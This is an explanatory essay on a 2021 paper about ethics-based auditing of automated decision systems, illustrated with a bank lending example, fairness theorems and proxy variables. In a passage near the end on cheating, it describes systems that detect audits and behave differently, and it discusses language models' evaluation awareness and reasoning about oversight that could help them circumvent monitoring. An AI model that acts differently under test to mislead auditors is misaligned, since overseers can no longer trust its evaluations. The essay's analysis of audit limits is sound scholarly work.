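# The constraints on ethics-based auditing of automated decision-making: Mökander, Morley, Taddeo and Floridi (2021)

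## The 2021 proposal: auditing automated decisions against ethical principles

Ethics-based auditing (EBA) is a structured process for assessing whether the present or past behaviour of a person, department or technical system is consistent with chosen ethical principles or norms. Accountants have long audited company books, computer scientists have studied how to audit software since the 1970s, and in 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues described the auditing of algorithms as promising but underexplored. By 2021 accounting firms, start-ups and regulators were drafting audit schemes for AI. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) thought these schemes lacked a theoretical foundation. They set out to explain why ethics-based audits should improve the way organisations use automated decisions, how to run the audits well, and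 where they fall short.

### Automated decisions and why they are hard to govern

Mökander et al. focus on automated decision-making systems (ADMS). They use a definition from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies such systems, which covers a decision-making model, the algorithm that turns the model into code, the input data, and the whole environment in which people use the system. If a bank uses software to accept or refuse applications for personal loans, the ADMS includes the model that links past payment behaviour to the risk of default, the code that computes a score, and the data on incomes, debts and addresses. It also includes the branch staff who may or may not overrule a refusal, the applicants, and whoever answers complaints.

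Mökander and colleagues trace the ethical problems of automated decision-making to its autonomy, complexity and scale. If the bank's software adjusts its scoring as new repayment data come in, nobody at the bank chose the exact rule that led to a given applicant's refusal, and the user, the owner and the manufacturer can each blame someone else. Complexity makes this worse, because even the developers of a neural network may be unable to link a refusal to a cause. At scale, one model can serve every branch in several countries, so its side effects spread further than anyone planned, and the people affected may disagree about what a fair decision is. Norms therefore become harder to agree on and to uphold.

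Automated decision-making is a matter of degree. A simple decision tree can count as an automated decision-making system (ADMS), and so can software that only makes recommendations to a loan officer who has the final say, although the paper opens with a narrower description of ADMS as autonomous, self-learning systems.

Older forms of oversight assume that a human interprets the rules. A loan officer, for example, can decide that a few missed payments during an illness should not count. Once the bank writes its rule into software, people have to make such judgments earlier, when they design and deploy the system. Looking for bugs is also not enough, because most serious errors come from flawed requirements. Mökander and colleagues borrow the phrase "fallacy of the broken part" for the instinct to find and fix a faulty component instead. If the requirements include a long domestic credit history,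 which recent immigrants cannot have, the bank's software could predict defaults exactly as specified and pass an audit of its code, yet still do harm.

### The gap between principles and practice

More than 75 organisations, including governments, companies and universities, had already published ethics guidelines. These broadly converge on five principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability (roughly, that people can understand a decision and know who is accountable for it). But adherence was voluntary, and few organisations had a way to check it. The principles also tend to make systems mechanical if interpreted strictly, and give developers no practical guidance if interpreted loosely. In one interview study, software developers considered ethics important in principle but remote from their daily work.

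That vagueness leaves room for abuse. *Ethics shopping* means picking principles from different sources to justify what an organisation already does. For example, the bank might read six guidelines and adopt from each only the clauses its present model already meets. *Ethics bluewashing* means making unsubstantiated claims about a system to look more ethical than one is. The bank would be doing this if it advertised "fair AI lending" without ever having compared its refusal rates across groups. An audit is supposed to help against both by making the organisation state its principles and then produce evidence.

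### What the audit is, and what it is not

In the audit that Mökander and colleagues propose, the organisation follows a regular process, records what it does, and opens the record to someone outside the normal chain of command. This makes part of the causal chain behind a decision visible and lets people work out who should answer for a harm. Mökander and colleagues do not expect the audit to settle what the organisation should do next.

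They distinguish EBA from related practices. A code of conduct states principles, whereas an audit has to demonstrate adherence to a baseline, the principles or criteria against which the auditor compares their findings. A certificate is an official document issued by a third party. An audit can provide the basis for one, but an organisation can also audit itself for internal purposes. EBA differs from a legal check because it is "post-compliance", meaning that it concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond what the law requires, so the bank might satisfy every lending statute and still fail the audit.

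Finally, EBA leaves the choice of values to the organisation, which may use the European Union's ethics guidelines as its baseline, or the OECD's, or write its own, provided that the set is coherent and justifiable. This keeps the method usable in places with different ethical views, but it also makes ethics shopping possible again, since a bank that writes its own baseline can write one it already meets. The paper's answer is that the organisation must communicate its choice openly and justify it, which exposes the choice to criticism. That is reasonable where the organisation publishes its baseline, but the definition also allows purely internal audits, in which nobody outside would see it.

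### Roles, kinds of audit and the eight steps

The bank's executives remain responsible for the system and must identify and carry out the steps that make the lending software ethically sound. The independent auditor has the smaller job of verifying the bank's claims about its processes and software, and making sure that enough documentation exists to answer a public authority or a refused applicant. Regulators monitor the bank's compliance on behalf of the government and the people subject to its decisions. They can also support voluntary audits by creating standard reporting formats and ways to share information.

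The auditor can examine the software in three ways. A functionality audit examines why the bank automates its decisions and on what grounds it refuses people. A code audit reviews the source code. An impact audit measures the type, severity and prevalence of the effects, such as who gets refused and what happens to them afterwards. Mökander and colleagues want auditors to combine all three. At the bank, for example, tools such as SHAP, which calculate how much each input contributed to a prediction, might show that the model gave no weight to ethnicity without revealing that postcode had served as a proxy for it. An impact audit could detect the resulting gap in refusals.

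For the order of work they turn to existing frameworks, most of which converge on a form of impact assessment. The Information Accountability Foundation summarised it in 2019 in eight steps, here applied to the loan system:

1. Describe the purpose of the system.
2. Define the standards or verifiable criteria for judging it, for instance a maximum gap in refusal rates between comparable groups of borrowers.
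3. Disclose the process, with a full account of the data and of everyone involved, including outside vendors.
4. Assess the impact on individuals, communities and the environment.
5. Evaluate whether the benefits and the mitigated risks justify using the system.
6. Determine how far the system is reliable, safe and transparent.
7. Document the results and the considerations behind them.
8. Reflect and evaluate again at intervals, so that the findings feed back into the work.

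Most of this is record-keeping and measurement. Steps 2 and 5 require ethical judgments, which is in slight tension with the claim that EBA leaves value choices alone. Given the division of roles, management presumably has to decide whether cheaper credit for many justifies wrongful refusals for some, and the auditor checks that management gave reasons.

### Five features in February, seven criteria in July

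In February, two of the four researchers, Mökander and Floridi (2021), published a short commentary, *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, proposing that auditing should be continuous, holistic, dialectic, strategic and design-driven. The July paper proposed seven criteria, that auditing should be holistic, traceable, accountable, strategic, dialectic and continuous, and should drive re-design.

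At the bank, a *holistic* auditor would look beyond the score and compare the software with the loan officers it replaced, because an output can't be judged biased without some knowledge of the alternatives. They would also ask applicants and branch staff, as well as engineers, which measures of performance matter. To make the audit *traceable*, they would ask for a log showing who selected the training data, who approved the cut-off for refusals, and when. The bank would not have to publish the log, because Mökander and colleagues distinguish traceability from full transparency, which could expose private data or trade secrets. To make the audit *accountable*, the auditor would check that each policy has a named person responsible for it, that breaches bring proportionate sanctions, and that whistle-blowers have a channel they can use.

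A *strategic* audit extends to incentives. If the bank pays its managers by loan volume, the auditor should report that its bonus scheme conflicts with its fairness policy. In a *dialectic* audit, the auditor presses the bank on why it defined risk as it did and works out suitable tests with its staff, instead of checking its answers against a list. A *continuous* audit goes on after launch, with the auditor tracking refusals each month as the economy and the applicants change. An audit *drives re-design* if its findings go back to the developers and lead them to change the next version of the software.

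Four items appear on both lists. In February, "design-driven" meant that developers should build in interpretability and robustness from the start and that audits should feed into the design process. The July wording emphasizes the feedback, since designers cannot foresee everything a system will do in a complex setting. The substantive additions in July are traceability and accountability. Mökander and Floridi had already listed the allocation of accountability as a benefit of auditing, and in July it became a condition for auditing well. This is an improvement because an audit could have had all five February features and still left nobody answerable for what it found.

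Mökander and colleagues call the seven criteria aspirational and do not expect an organisation to meet them all at once. Even an audit that met all seven would face the sixteen constraints that they list in four groups at the end of the paper.

### Collaboration and independence

One of the criteria is that the auditor should develop methods together with the system's owner. This is in tension with the definition of auditing, which presupposes that the two are operationally independent. There is no formal contradiction, because a designated unit inside the bank counts as independent if it runs outside the regular chain of command. But an auditor who has helped design the tests and then advised on the redesign is partly assessing their own work, and an outside firm may also want its contract renewed.

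Mökander and colleagues recognise the danger that auditors will be too lenient with their clients. Their remedy, which they give only one sentence, is that both the auditor and the system owner should lose their licences when a system fails.

This presupposes licences and an authority that can withdraw them, but Mökander et al. define EBA as a voluntary practice that goes beyond legal compliance. They also say that a clear institutional structure is lacking, and in Britain it still is. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) judged that setting up a regulated industry body and professional standard immediately "may be premature". In June 2026 the trade association techUK, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), welcomed a new consortium that is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, but still counted the absence of a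 professional body among the sector's problems. Certification of auditors remains a later step.

The remedy also needs a definition of failure. Just after proposing it, Mökander and colleagues concede that it is difficult to ensure that a system contains no bias. Few sensible people will audit loan software if they can lose their licence over any biased outcome, but the threat is remote if only a public scandal counts as failure. A joint penalty also gives both parties a reason to stay silent. An auditor who discovers in year two that they missed something in year one would be reporting their own mistake, so the threat works only if somebody else is likely to find the failure.

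Other professions rely on safeguards that apply before anything goes wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, lists several: public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and auditee, disclosure of financial ties, and restrictions on selling other services to the same client. The last would directly affect the dialectic criterion, because feedback on a re-design is hard to distinguish from consultancy. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits concerned with how the parts of AI systems work together, found that over half of the documents did not even specify an auditor's role. However, more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the finding reflects research more than practice.

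### The evidence available in 2021

For the July paper, a synthesis of existing work, Mökander and colleagues searched five databases for work published after 2011 and included 122 articles and reports. They also examined 18 schemes, chosen because they were recent, relevant and from reputable organisations. Ten were frameworks, such as Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and the draft guidance of the UK's data protection regulator. Eight were tools, including IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, which help developers measure how a model treats different groups.

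Mökander, Morley, Taddeo and Floridi ran no trial of their own, such as applying the seven criteria to a bank or comparing audited systems with unaudited ones. Their claim that even imperfect audits can make a real difference to how organisations design systems may well be right, but they inferred it from other people's proposals and early pilots.

An earlier study, *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019), measured how commercial software that classified faces as male or female changed after an audit called Gender Shades. The audit had named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. In August 2018 the researchers tested the new versions on the same photographs. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by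 between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The researchers also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%.

The before-and-after change is large, and the timing makes it plausible that the audit caused much of it. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker because Gender Shades had no earlier results for them, so nobody can say whether they had improved more slowly or by how much. The audit was also rather different from the kind proposed in 2021. Outsiders tested the products without the companies' cooperation and publicly named the companies. The pressure came from publicity and competition, and the auditors and companies did not work together on methods. It was an impact audit, so the auditors had no access to the code or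 to the companies' reasons.

It also had a narrow effect. *Saving Face* (2020) tested facial analysis products on several tasks. It found that Amazon's and Microsoft's products had their smallest gaps between groups on gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested both. Companies might fix only the problems that outside auditors have publicly measured.

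## Conceptual and technical constraints in the July 2021 paper

Mökander and colleagues list four conceptual and four technical constraints. The conceptual constraints come from disagreement about values and from the limits of measurement. Neither new technology nor a political decision can easily remove them, so organisations have to manage them continuously, with some tolerance for people who hold other values. The technical constraints come from the autonomy, complexity and scale of automated decision-making systems (ADMS). These constraints depend on time and context, and Mökander and colleagues expect research to relieve or transform them.

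This is a prediction as well as a classification, and it fits some of the eight constraints better than others.

### Disagreement about what fairness means

The first conceptual constraint is the lack of consensus on high-level principles. Published guidelines broadly agree on five principles, but mainly in their wording. Mökander and colleagues say that such guidelines often hide unresolved disputes, and they count more than six definitions of fairness in the literature. One of these, *demographic parity*, would require a bank to approve loans for the same share of applicants in each group. Another, *equality of opportunity*, would require it to approve the same share of those applicants in each group who would repay.

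Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans. In group A 60 would repay, in group B 30 would, and the bank somehow knows which ones. It could adopt any of three policies:

| Policy | Applicants approved (A / B) | Repayers approved (A / B) | Non-repayers approved (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly the repayers | 60% / 30% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Approve 45 in each group, repayers first | 45% / 45% | 75% / 100% | 0% / 21% |
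| Approve 60 in each group, repayers first | 60% / 60% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 43% |

Approving everyone who will repay and no one else gives equality of opportunity but not demographic parity. Approving 45 people in each group gives parity, but 15 people in A who would repay are denied loans, and 15 people in B get loans they won't repay. Approving 60 in each group satisfies both definitions but results in 30 bad loans, all in group B.

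In their introduction, Mökander and colleagues call individual fairness, demographic parity and equality of opportunity "mutually exclusive". This overstates the conflict between demographic parity and equality of opportunity, since the policy of approving 60 in each group satisfies both. They are more careful when they discuss the constraints later, saying that some definitions exclude each other and that satisfying one can increase discrimination according to another. For example, a bank that switched from approving exactly the repayers to approving 45 in each group would gain demographic parity but lose equality of opportunity.

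*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey of definitions, counts lending among the cases where finding all the good applicants matters most, which favours equality of opportunity as the measure. But the 30 bad loans do serious harm, and not only to the bank. Borrowers who default can lose their savings and their credit record. The loans also harm the group. *Classification*, a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but selects carefully in only one. The carelessly selected group later appears to perform worse and acquires a bad track record. If the bank approved 60 in each group, half of B's borrowers and none of A's would default, and the developers would train the next model on those results.

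### What the theorems rule out

If the bank must also treat non-repayers in the two groups alike, it can no longer meet every requirement and still favour applicants who would repay. Suppose that in both groups it approves a share *T* of repayers (the true-positive rate) and a share *F* of non-repayers (the false-positive rate). It then approves 0.6*T* + 0.4*F* of group A and 0.3*T* + 0.7*F* of group B. Demographic parity requires these to be equal, so 0.3*T* = 0.3*F*, and *T* = *F*. Someone who would repay then has the same chance of a loan as someone who wouldn't, so the decisions carry no information about repayment.

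Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove the general case. If *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the repayment rates, the three requirements together imply that

(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)(*T* − *F*) = 0,

so either the groups repay at equal rates or *T* = *F*. Their invented mortgage data also confirm that parity and equality of opportunity can coexist. In one case 33% of one group and 10% of the other would repay, yet the bank approves 30% of each group and 70% of the repayers in each. The difference shows up among the non-repayers, of whom it approves 10% in one group and about 26% in the other.

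A separate theorem concerns risk scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider two groups of people who either have some property, such as repaying, or lack it. They set three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: in each group, among the people who receive a score of *v*, the expected fraction who have the property is *v*.
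- *Balance for the negative class*: people who lack the property receive the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that scores can meet all three conditions only if the data allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same fraction of each group has the property. For instance, the bank could give everyone in group A a score of 0.6 and everyone in group B a score of 0.3. The scores would be calibrated, but repayers in A would average 0.6 and repayers in B only 0.3. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the conditions hold within a small tolerance, the data must come close to allowing perfect prediction or having equal base rates, and closer as the tolerance shrinks.

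Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly distinguish demographic parity from their three conditions. Better technology also affects the two results differently. With perfect prediction, the bank could meet all three conditions by giving repayers a score of 1 and everyone else 0. It would then approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so a better model would not bring parity any closer. Going back to human loan officers wouldn't help either, since the theorem applies to their scores too.

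Real lending data show similar conflicts. In *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan used US Federal Reserve figures on the credit scores and repayment records of 174,047 people in 2003. They assumed that a bad loan costs a lender six times what a good one earns, and looked for the most profitable cut-offs under different rules. When they required equal approval rates, the false-positive rate for Black borrowers was more than three times that for Asian borrowers. A single cut-off for everyone earned more than equal error rates, which earned more than equal approval rates.

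An auditor can tell the bank the approval and error rates for each group, whether they meet the definition the bank has adopted, and roughly what it would cost to adopt another. The auditor can't derive from these figures which definition the bank ought to adopt. Mökander and colleagues treat that as a normative question and leave it to the bank. Two banks could therefore treat the same applicant differently and both pass the audit.

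Even the reporting is harder than the table suggests, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Bargh and colleagues point out that demographic parity doesn't require this knowledge, which helps explain why many legal and professional frameworks use it. Auditors may report the measure they can calculate when the bank promised something else. They also can't tell from the rates alone whether a gap of 60% to 30% comes from a prejudiced rule or from income inequality that existed before anyone applied.

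### Trade-offs, side effects and lost detail

The second conceptual constraint is that legitimate values conflict. A public service can use personal data to tailor what it offers, but this reduces privacy. Automation can make life more convenient but reduce people's control over it. Mökander and colleagues propose that auditors assess whether an organisation identified such conflicts, evaluated the options and told the people affected. They hope for resolutions that are at least "publicly defensible", even when imperfect.

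This is better than leaving the choice hidden in the code, but it is a fairly weak test, because the bank could write a respectable justification for any of the three policies in the table. If the bank refused a good borrower in group A under the second policy, the borrower would learn the bank's reasons but get no further remedy from the audit. Mökander and colleagues also want audits to give different stakeholders a voice, but they do not say whose objection should be enough to change the policy.

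The third constraint is the difficulty of quantifying externalities, the effects of a system on people other than those who run it or choose to use it. Someone the bank refuses may turn to a more expensive lender. If the bank refuses many people in one district, businesses there may close several years later, after interest rates, rents and the software have all changed. The causal chain is indirect, and the auditor cannot observe what would have happened in the district if the bank had approved the loans.

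Mökander and colleagues propose continuous monitoring in response to this constraint, but they concede in their conclusion that nobody can anticipate every long-term and indirect consequence of a decision. They also warn that a tool that claims to capture ethics mathematically encourages the belief that a social problem has a technical solution, while one that checks only minimum requirements gives organisations little reason to do more. They do not say where between the two a good tool would lie. The bank could follow a sample of refused applicants for a few years to catch some of the more immediate effects, but it would still have to guess what would have happened if it had approved them.

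Fourth, explanations lose information when they simplify. Mökander and colleagues observe that people lose local knowledge and context when they turn social phenomena into numbers. A letter that gives "too many missed payments" as the reason for a refusal may be accurate but omit that the applicant missed them all during one illness. A national figure for the gap between groups can hide one branch where the gap is three times as large.

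Mökander et al. propose fitting each explanation to its reader and purpose. They distinguish explanations that compare a case with other examples, explanations of how the model works, and explanations that compare a system's stated purpose with its measured results. The applicant might get a comparison with similar people whom the bank approved, and the auditor an account of the model. This helps each reader, but somebody at the bank still decides what to leave out, and an applicant who sees only their own explanation can't tell whether the omission matters. A complete explanation would be as complicated as the system, so in that sense the constraint is permanent. But better tools can reduce how much is lost, which makes the constraint less purely conceptual than its place in the table implies.

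### Opacity, and what SHAP scores can miss

The first technical constraint is that complex systems are opaque. Mökander and colleagues add that complexity obscures who is responsible for a harm and makes a system difficult to audit without disturbing it.

SHAP, one of the tools meant to make predictions easier to interpret, takes the difference between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the inputs. Suppose the bank's model uses only postcode and income. The average score is 60 out of 100, and one applicant gets 30. With only her postcode, the expected score would be 45, and with only her income it would be 50. Adding postcode first lowers the score by 15 points, and adding it after income lowers it by 20, so SHAP assigns postcode the average, −17.5. By the same method income gets −12.5, and the two add up to the 30 points by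 which her score falls below the average.

The tool assigns no points to ethnicity because ethnicity was never an input to the model. This describes the model correctly, but if most people in the applicant's postcode belong to one ethnic group, part of the 17.5 points may in effect be a penalty for ethnicity. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that tools of this kind may miss such proxy variables.

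In a model with two inputs, an auditor might guess that postcode is a proxy for group membership. This is much harder in a large model because, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, many features that each correlate only slightly with group membership can together predict it accurately. If developers delete the sensitive attribute from the data, a model trained on the rest can reconstruct it and make essentially the same decisions. SHAP would then divide the effect among dozens of seemingly harmless inputs, none with a score large enough to attract attention.

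The auditor can look for proxies by training a second model to predict ethnicity from the bank's inputs. If the predictions are accurate, the inputs contain information about ethnicity, but the bank's model may not use it, so the auditor would also have to compare outcomes between groups. Both steps require records of ethnicity. Postcode may also be genuinely relevant to the risk of default, so the auditor would still have to make a value judgement about how much of its influence is justified.

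Research since 2021 has made neural networks somewhat less opaque. Many researchers had given up on interpreting neurons directly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap instead examined what each neuron adds to a language model's output, and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they showed that neurons can help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that developers have trained further for a particular purpose.

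Other findings are less encouraging. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per word or word fragment as the smallest. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved its focus from fully understanding how models work to nearer-term safety problems. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this is partly because a recent model can solve far more without writing out its reasoning, so people who check that reasoning may miss more.

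"Relieved or transformed" was therefore a fair forecast for opacity, which has been considerably relieved and transformed. However, these studies concern language models, and most of the methods require access to a model's internal workings, so they are less useful to an outside auditor who can only submit test applications to a bank.

### Private data, changing software and unrealistic tests

An audit can expose private data. To check the loan software thoroughly, an auditor may want incomes, debts, addresses and repayment histories, and each additional person who handles these records could leak them. Mökander and colleagues suggest giving outside auditors privileged and secure access, so that they can verify the developer's claims without publishing the records. They admit that most audit schemes in 2021 did not protect users' data from the auditors.

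If there are two groups, two possible decisions and two possible outcomes, the auditor needs only eight totals to check every group definition of fairness discussed above. The bank could supply those totals without handing over any applications, but the auditor would then have to trust the bank's arithmetic or check it against at least some of the records. Technology can reduce how much the auditor sees, but the bank and its customers must still decide how much exposure to accept for a more reliable audit.

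The third technical constraint comes from agile development, in which a team releases small changes frequently and revises its requirements as it learns what customers want. A conventional audit compares a finished product with requirements fixed in advance. By the time the auditor reports on the bank's model, the developers may have replaced it, and even a new cut-off score can alter the approval rates of both groups.

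Mökander and colleagues recommend "living traceability", a set of methods that provide snapshots of a program in real time during development. If a gap between groups appears in March, the auditor can use the snapshots to find the version that introduced it. This helps assign responsibility, but only after the problem has appeared. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor can't ensure the compliance of a system that does not exist yet. Somebody also has to decide which changes are large enough to require a new audit before release. That decision belongs more to management or regulators than to researchers, so the forecast that technical advances will ease the constraints doesn't fit this one well.

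Finally, a system may behave differently in use than in tests, even if it does not detect that it is being tested. Its behaviour depends on its data and surroundings, and a laboratory reproduces only some of these. The bank might test its model on last year's applicants and then launch it during a recession, or find that branch staff overrule refusals for customers they know. Mökander and colleagues would supplement simulations with continuous audits of the live system. Their example is live experimentation, in which developers release a feature under controlled conditions and analyse the data it generates.

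At the bank, this could mean using a new cut-off for a small random share of applicants. If the new cut-off is lower, the bank also learns whether some people it would otherwise have refused repay their loans, which fills part of the gap in its knowledge about equality of opportunity. But the results arrive slowly. Bargh and colleagues imagine a bank that predicts repayment over ten years, and an agile team would replace the model many times in that period. Some applicants in the experiment will also receive loans they can't repay or miss out on loans the old rule would have given them. Before running it, the bank has to decide how many such cases it will accept, and in which group.

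## Economic, social, organisational and institutional constraints in the July 2021 paper

Even with good methods, an auditor needs someone to pay for the audit, give access to the system and act on the findings. The remaining eight constraints concern these conditions. Mökander and colleagues trace the five economic and social constraints to the incentives of different actors. Unless these incentives match the ethical aims of ethics-based auditing (EBA), they make it less feasible and less effective. The three organisational and institutional constraints concern how to set audits up, and they depend on legal sanctions and therefore on who holds power.

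### Costs and competition

Mökander and colleagues warn that audits may burden smaller companies disproportionately. Much of an audit's cost doesn't depend on the organisation's size. Suppose auditing loan software costs £50,000 a year. A bank with 500,000 applications a year pays 10p for each, while a small lender with 2,000 pays £25. Mökander and colleagues also say that governments will probably impose licences only on certain sectors, such as healthcare and air traffic.

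They argue that society should distribute the costs and benefits so that no group or sector bears an undue burden, but they don't say how. A regulator could allow small lenders a simpler audit, but a wrongful refusal from a small lender harms a borrower just as much as one from a large lender. Lenders that buy the same software could share the cost of auditing its code. Each would still need its own impact audit, because each has different applicants.

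An audit also takes time, and companies that pursue rapid technological progress have little of it. Mökander and colleagues describe these companies as caught between the benefits of disruptive innovation and their social responsibility, and think they may not act ethically without oversight. But Mökander and Floridi warn that overly strict laws could stifle innovation and undermine the legitimacy of law enforcement.

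Fear and ignorance can lead people to avoid useful technology, so Mökander and colleagues hope that audits will partly pay for themselves by increasing public trust and therefore demand. But this works only if customers can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Suppose the bank delays its new software by three months for a full audit, while a rival launches immediately with a short report from a friendly consultant. If both advertise an "audited" system, the rival gets the same trust for less money and takes some of the bank's customers in the meantime. A rule that applied to both would remove this disadvantage, so the constraint is partly an argument against leaving audits voluntary.

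### Cheating and the recognition of tests

Mökander and colleagues warn that an audited system may trick the auditor, and they give the diesel emissions scandal as an example. Volkswagen installed software in its cars that detected laboratory tests and cut emissions until the test ended, so cars that polluted far more on the road still passed. Measurements on ordinary roads eventually exposed the difference.

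In this case people cheated, and the software did what they had designed it to do. A bank could do something similar by identifying the auditor's test applications, perhaps because they all come from one account, and sending them to a more lenient model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out a subtler method: developers who know the tests can adjust a model's outputs on those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. Fines and prosecutions can deter people from such schemes, but they are less useful against a system that has learned to behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

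That possibility has become more realistic. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that this language model is reliable across settings. It wants readers to weigh the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model can recognise a test without deceiving the tester, though. A loan officer who realises that an application is a test can still process it as usual, and deceives the auditor only by treating it differently to hide what normally happens. OpenAI makes a similar distinction about what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario it is working on. This reasoning is not harmful in itself, but a model needs it to circumvent monitoring. A good result is weaker evidence if the model recognised the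 test, but that recognition doesn't show that the model behaves badly elsewhere.

Two of Mökander and colleagues' general recommendations would help against cheating, though they offer no separate remedy for it. They want auditors to test many typical and atypical scenarios, which makes the tests harder to anticipate, and to continue auditing systems during live use, when there is no special test to detect. But auditors of a live system may depend on the bank's own logs, which a bank willing to rig a test may also be willing to falsify.

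### Changing norms

Automated systems may also change the standards by which people judge them, for example through *nudging*, which means influencing people's preferences by positive reinforcement or indirect suggestion. If the bank's app always suggests the longest repayment period first, customers may come to see ten years of debt as normal. An auditor who later asks them whether the suggestions are reasonable will be judging the software partly by opinions it helped to form.

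*Automation bias*, the tendency to trust information from a machine more than one's own judgement, makes this worse. Suppose the auditor agrees to begin a new audit whenever branch staff overrule more than 5% of the software's refusals. The share may fall from 8% to 1% because the software has improved, or because the staff no longer question it. In the second case, no new audit begins when the bank most needs one.

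Mökander and colleagues conclude that the transformative effects of these systems make it difficult to decide how to trigger and evaluate audits. The table in the February commentary similarly described the constraint as a challenge for "how to trigger audits". In the July table, Mökander and colleagues instead write that the transformative effects challenge notions of human dignity, although their discussion of the constraint doesn't mention dignity. These are different problems. An unreliable trigger is a practical problem that an auditor might solve with a better test, but an applicant might find it degrading to have a machine decide about them even if the audit took place on time and found no errors.

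They single out this constraint for further research and want audit design to be part of a wider debate about what kind of society people want. This doesn't help an individual auditor much. The bank could keep its original baseline and each year ask people who have never seen the software's decisions to judge a sample of cases. That would show whether norms had drifted, but not whether the drift was bad. Lenders once commonly treated married women as dependent on their husbands' credit, and an auditor who had held them to that norm would have blocked an improvement.

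### Audits and existing power

Companies often have more computing power than public authorities and know more about their own systems. Mökander and colleagues warn that industry representatives may withhold inside knowledge and use it to obtain weaker standards. Even if an audit reveals a flaw, the company may be powerful enough to avoid correcting it. Elsewhere they mention *ethics lobbying*, the use of ethics to delay or avoid good and necessary laws. A voluntary audit scheme would suit that purpose well, since an industry can present it as evidence that no law is needed.

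In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They worry that limited access will become permanent, because regulation often adopts established norms, which are then hard to change. The 2024 paper *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. Firms that both help write standards and sell audits against them have little reason to set standards that their clients would fail.

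In February, Mökander and Floridi had listed a sector-specific approach among the benefits of auditing. In July, writing with Morley and Taddeo, they warned that such approaches may shift power and responsibility from the courts to private actors. Both points can be true, because the people who could write the best tests for loan software know a lot about lending, and most of them work for lenders. One way to spread the expertise was TuringBox, an MIT project that let developers upload a system's source code for independent researchers to examine. But it ran only for a limited time, and participation was voluntary for developers.

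### Who audits whom

Mökander and colleagues think internal audits and audits by professional service firms both raise doubts about objectivity. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites cases outside AI in which auditors were less independent because the auditee selected, paid or employed them, and in which auditees could use non-disclosure agreements to hide findings. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes consultants who work under contract for the developer as second-party auditors, and argues that audits by researchers and civil society are vital too. These outsiders don't depend on the auditee for income, but the auditee has no obligation to give them access.

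Mökander and colleagues find a different solution more plausible, a regulatory body that oversees both system owners and auditors. They compare it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines before companies can sell them. A similar agency could approve certain types of automated decision-making system in advance, instead of leaving the courts to deal with harm afterwards.

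The comparison is imperfect. Mökander and colleagues say that the FDA tests medicines, but it mainly reviews trials run by manufacturers, so an equivalent agency for loan software would still depend on the bank's evidence. A medicine keeps the same composition after approval, whereas developers may change the software every week. The FDA also applies its own standards of safety and effectiveness. EBA lets the bank choose its baseline, so the agency would have to either impose one or approve software for meeting the bank's own standard.

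### What the auditor can see

Auditors may lack the information to evaluate a system because its owner wants to protect trade secrets, and an audit can require more staff and computing power than they have. Mökander and colleagues therefore consider ethics-based auditing infeasible unless strong regulation compels it or the owner cooperates. They add that auditors who don't know which applicants belong to a protected group can't determine whether a system affects that group disproportionately.

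Suppose an auditor learns that 200 people, 100 from each of two groups, applied to the bank and that it approved 90 of them. The bank may have approved 60 people from group A and 30 from group B, or 45 from each. There are 91 possible splits, from 90 and 0 to 0 and 90, and the auditor can't tell which one occurred without a group label for each applicant.

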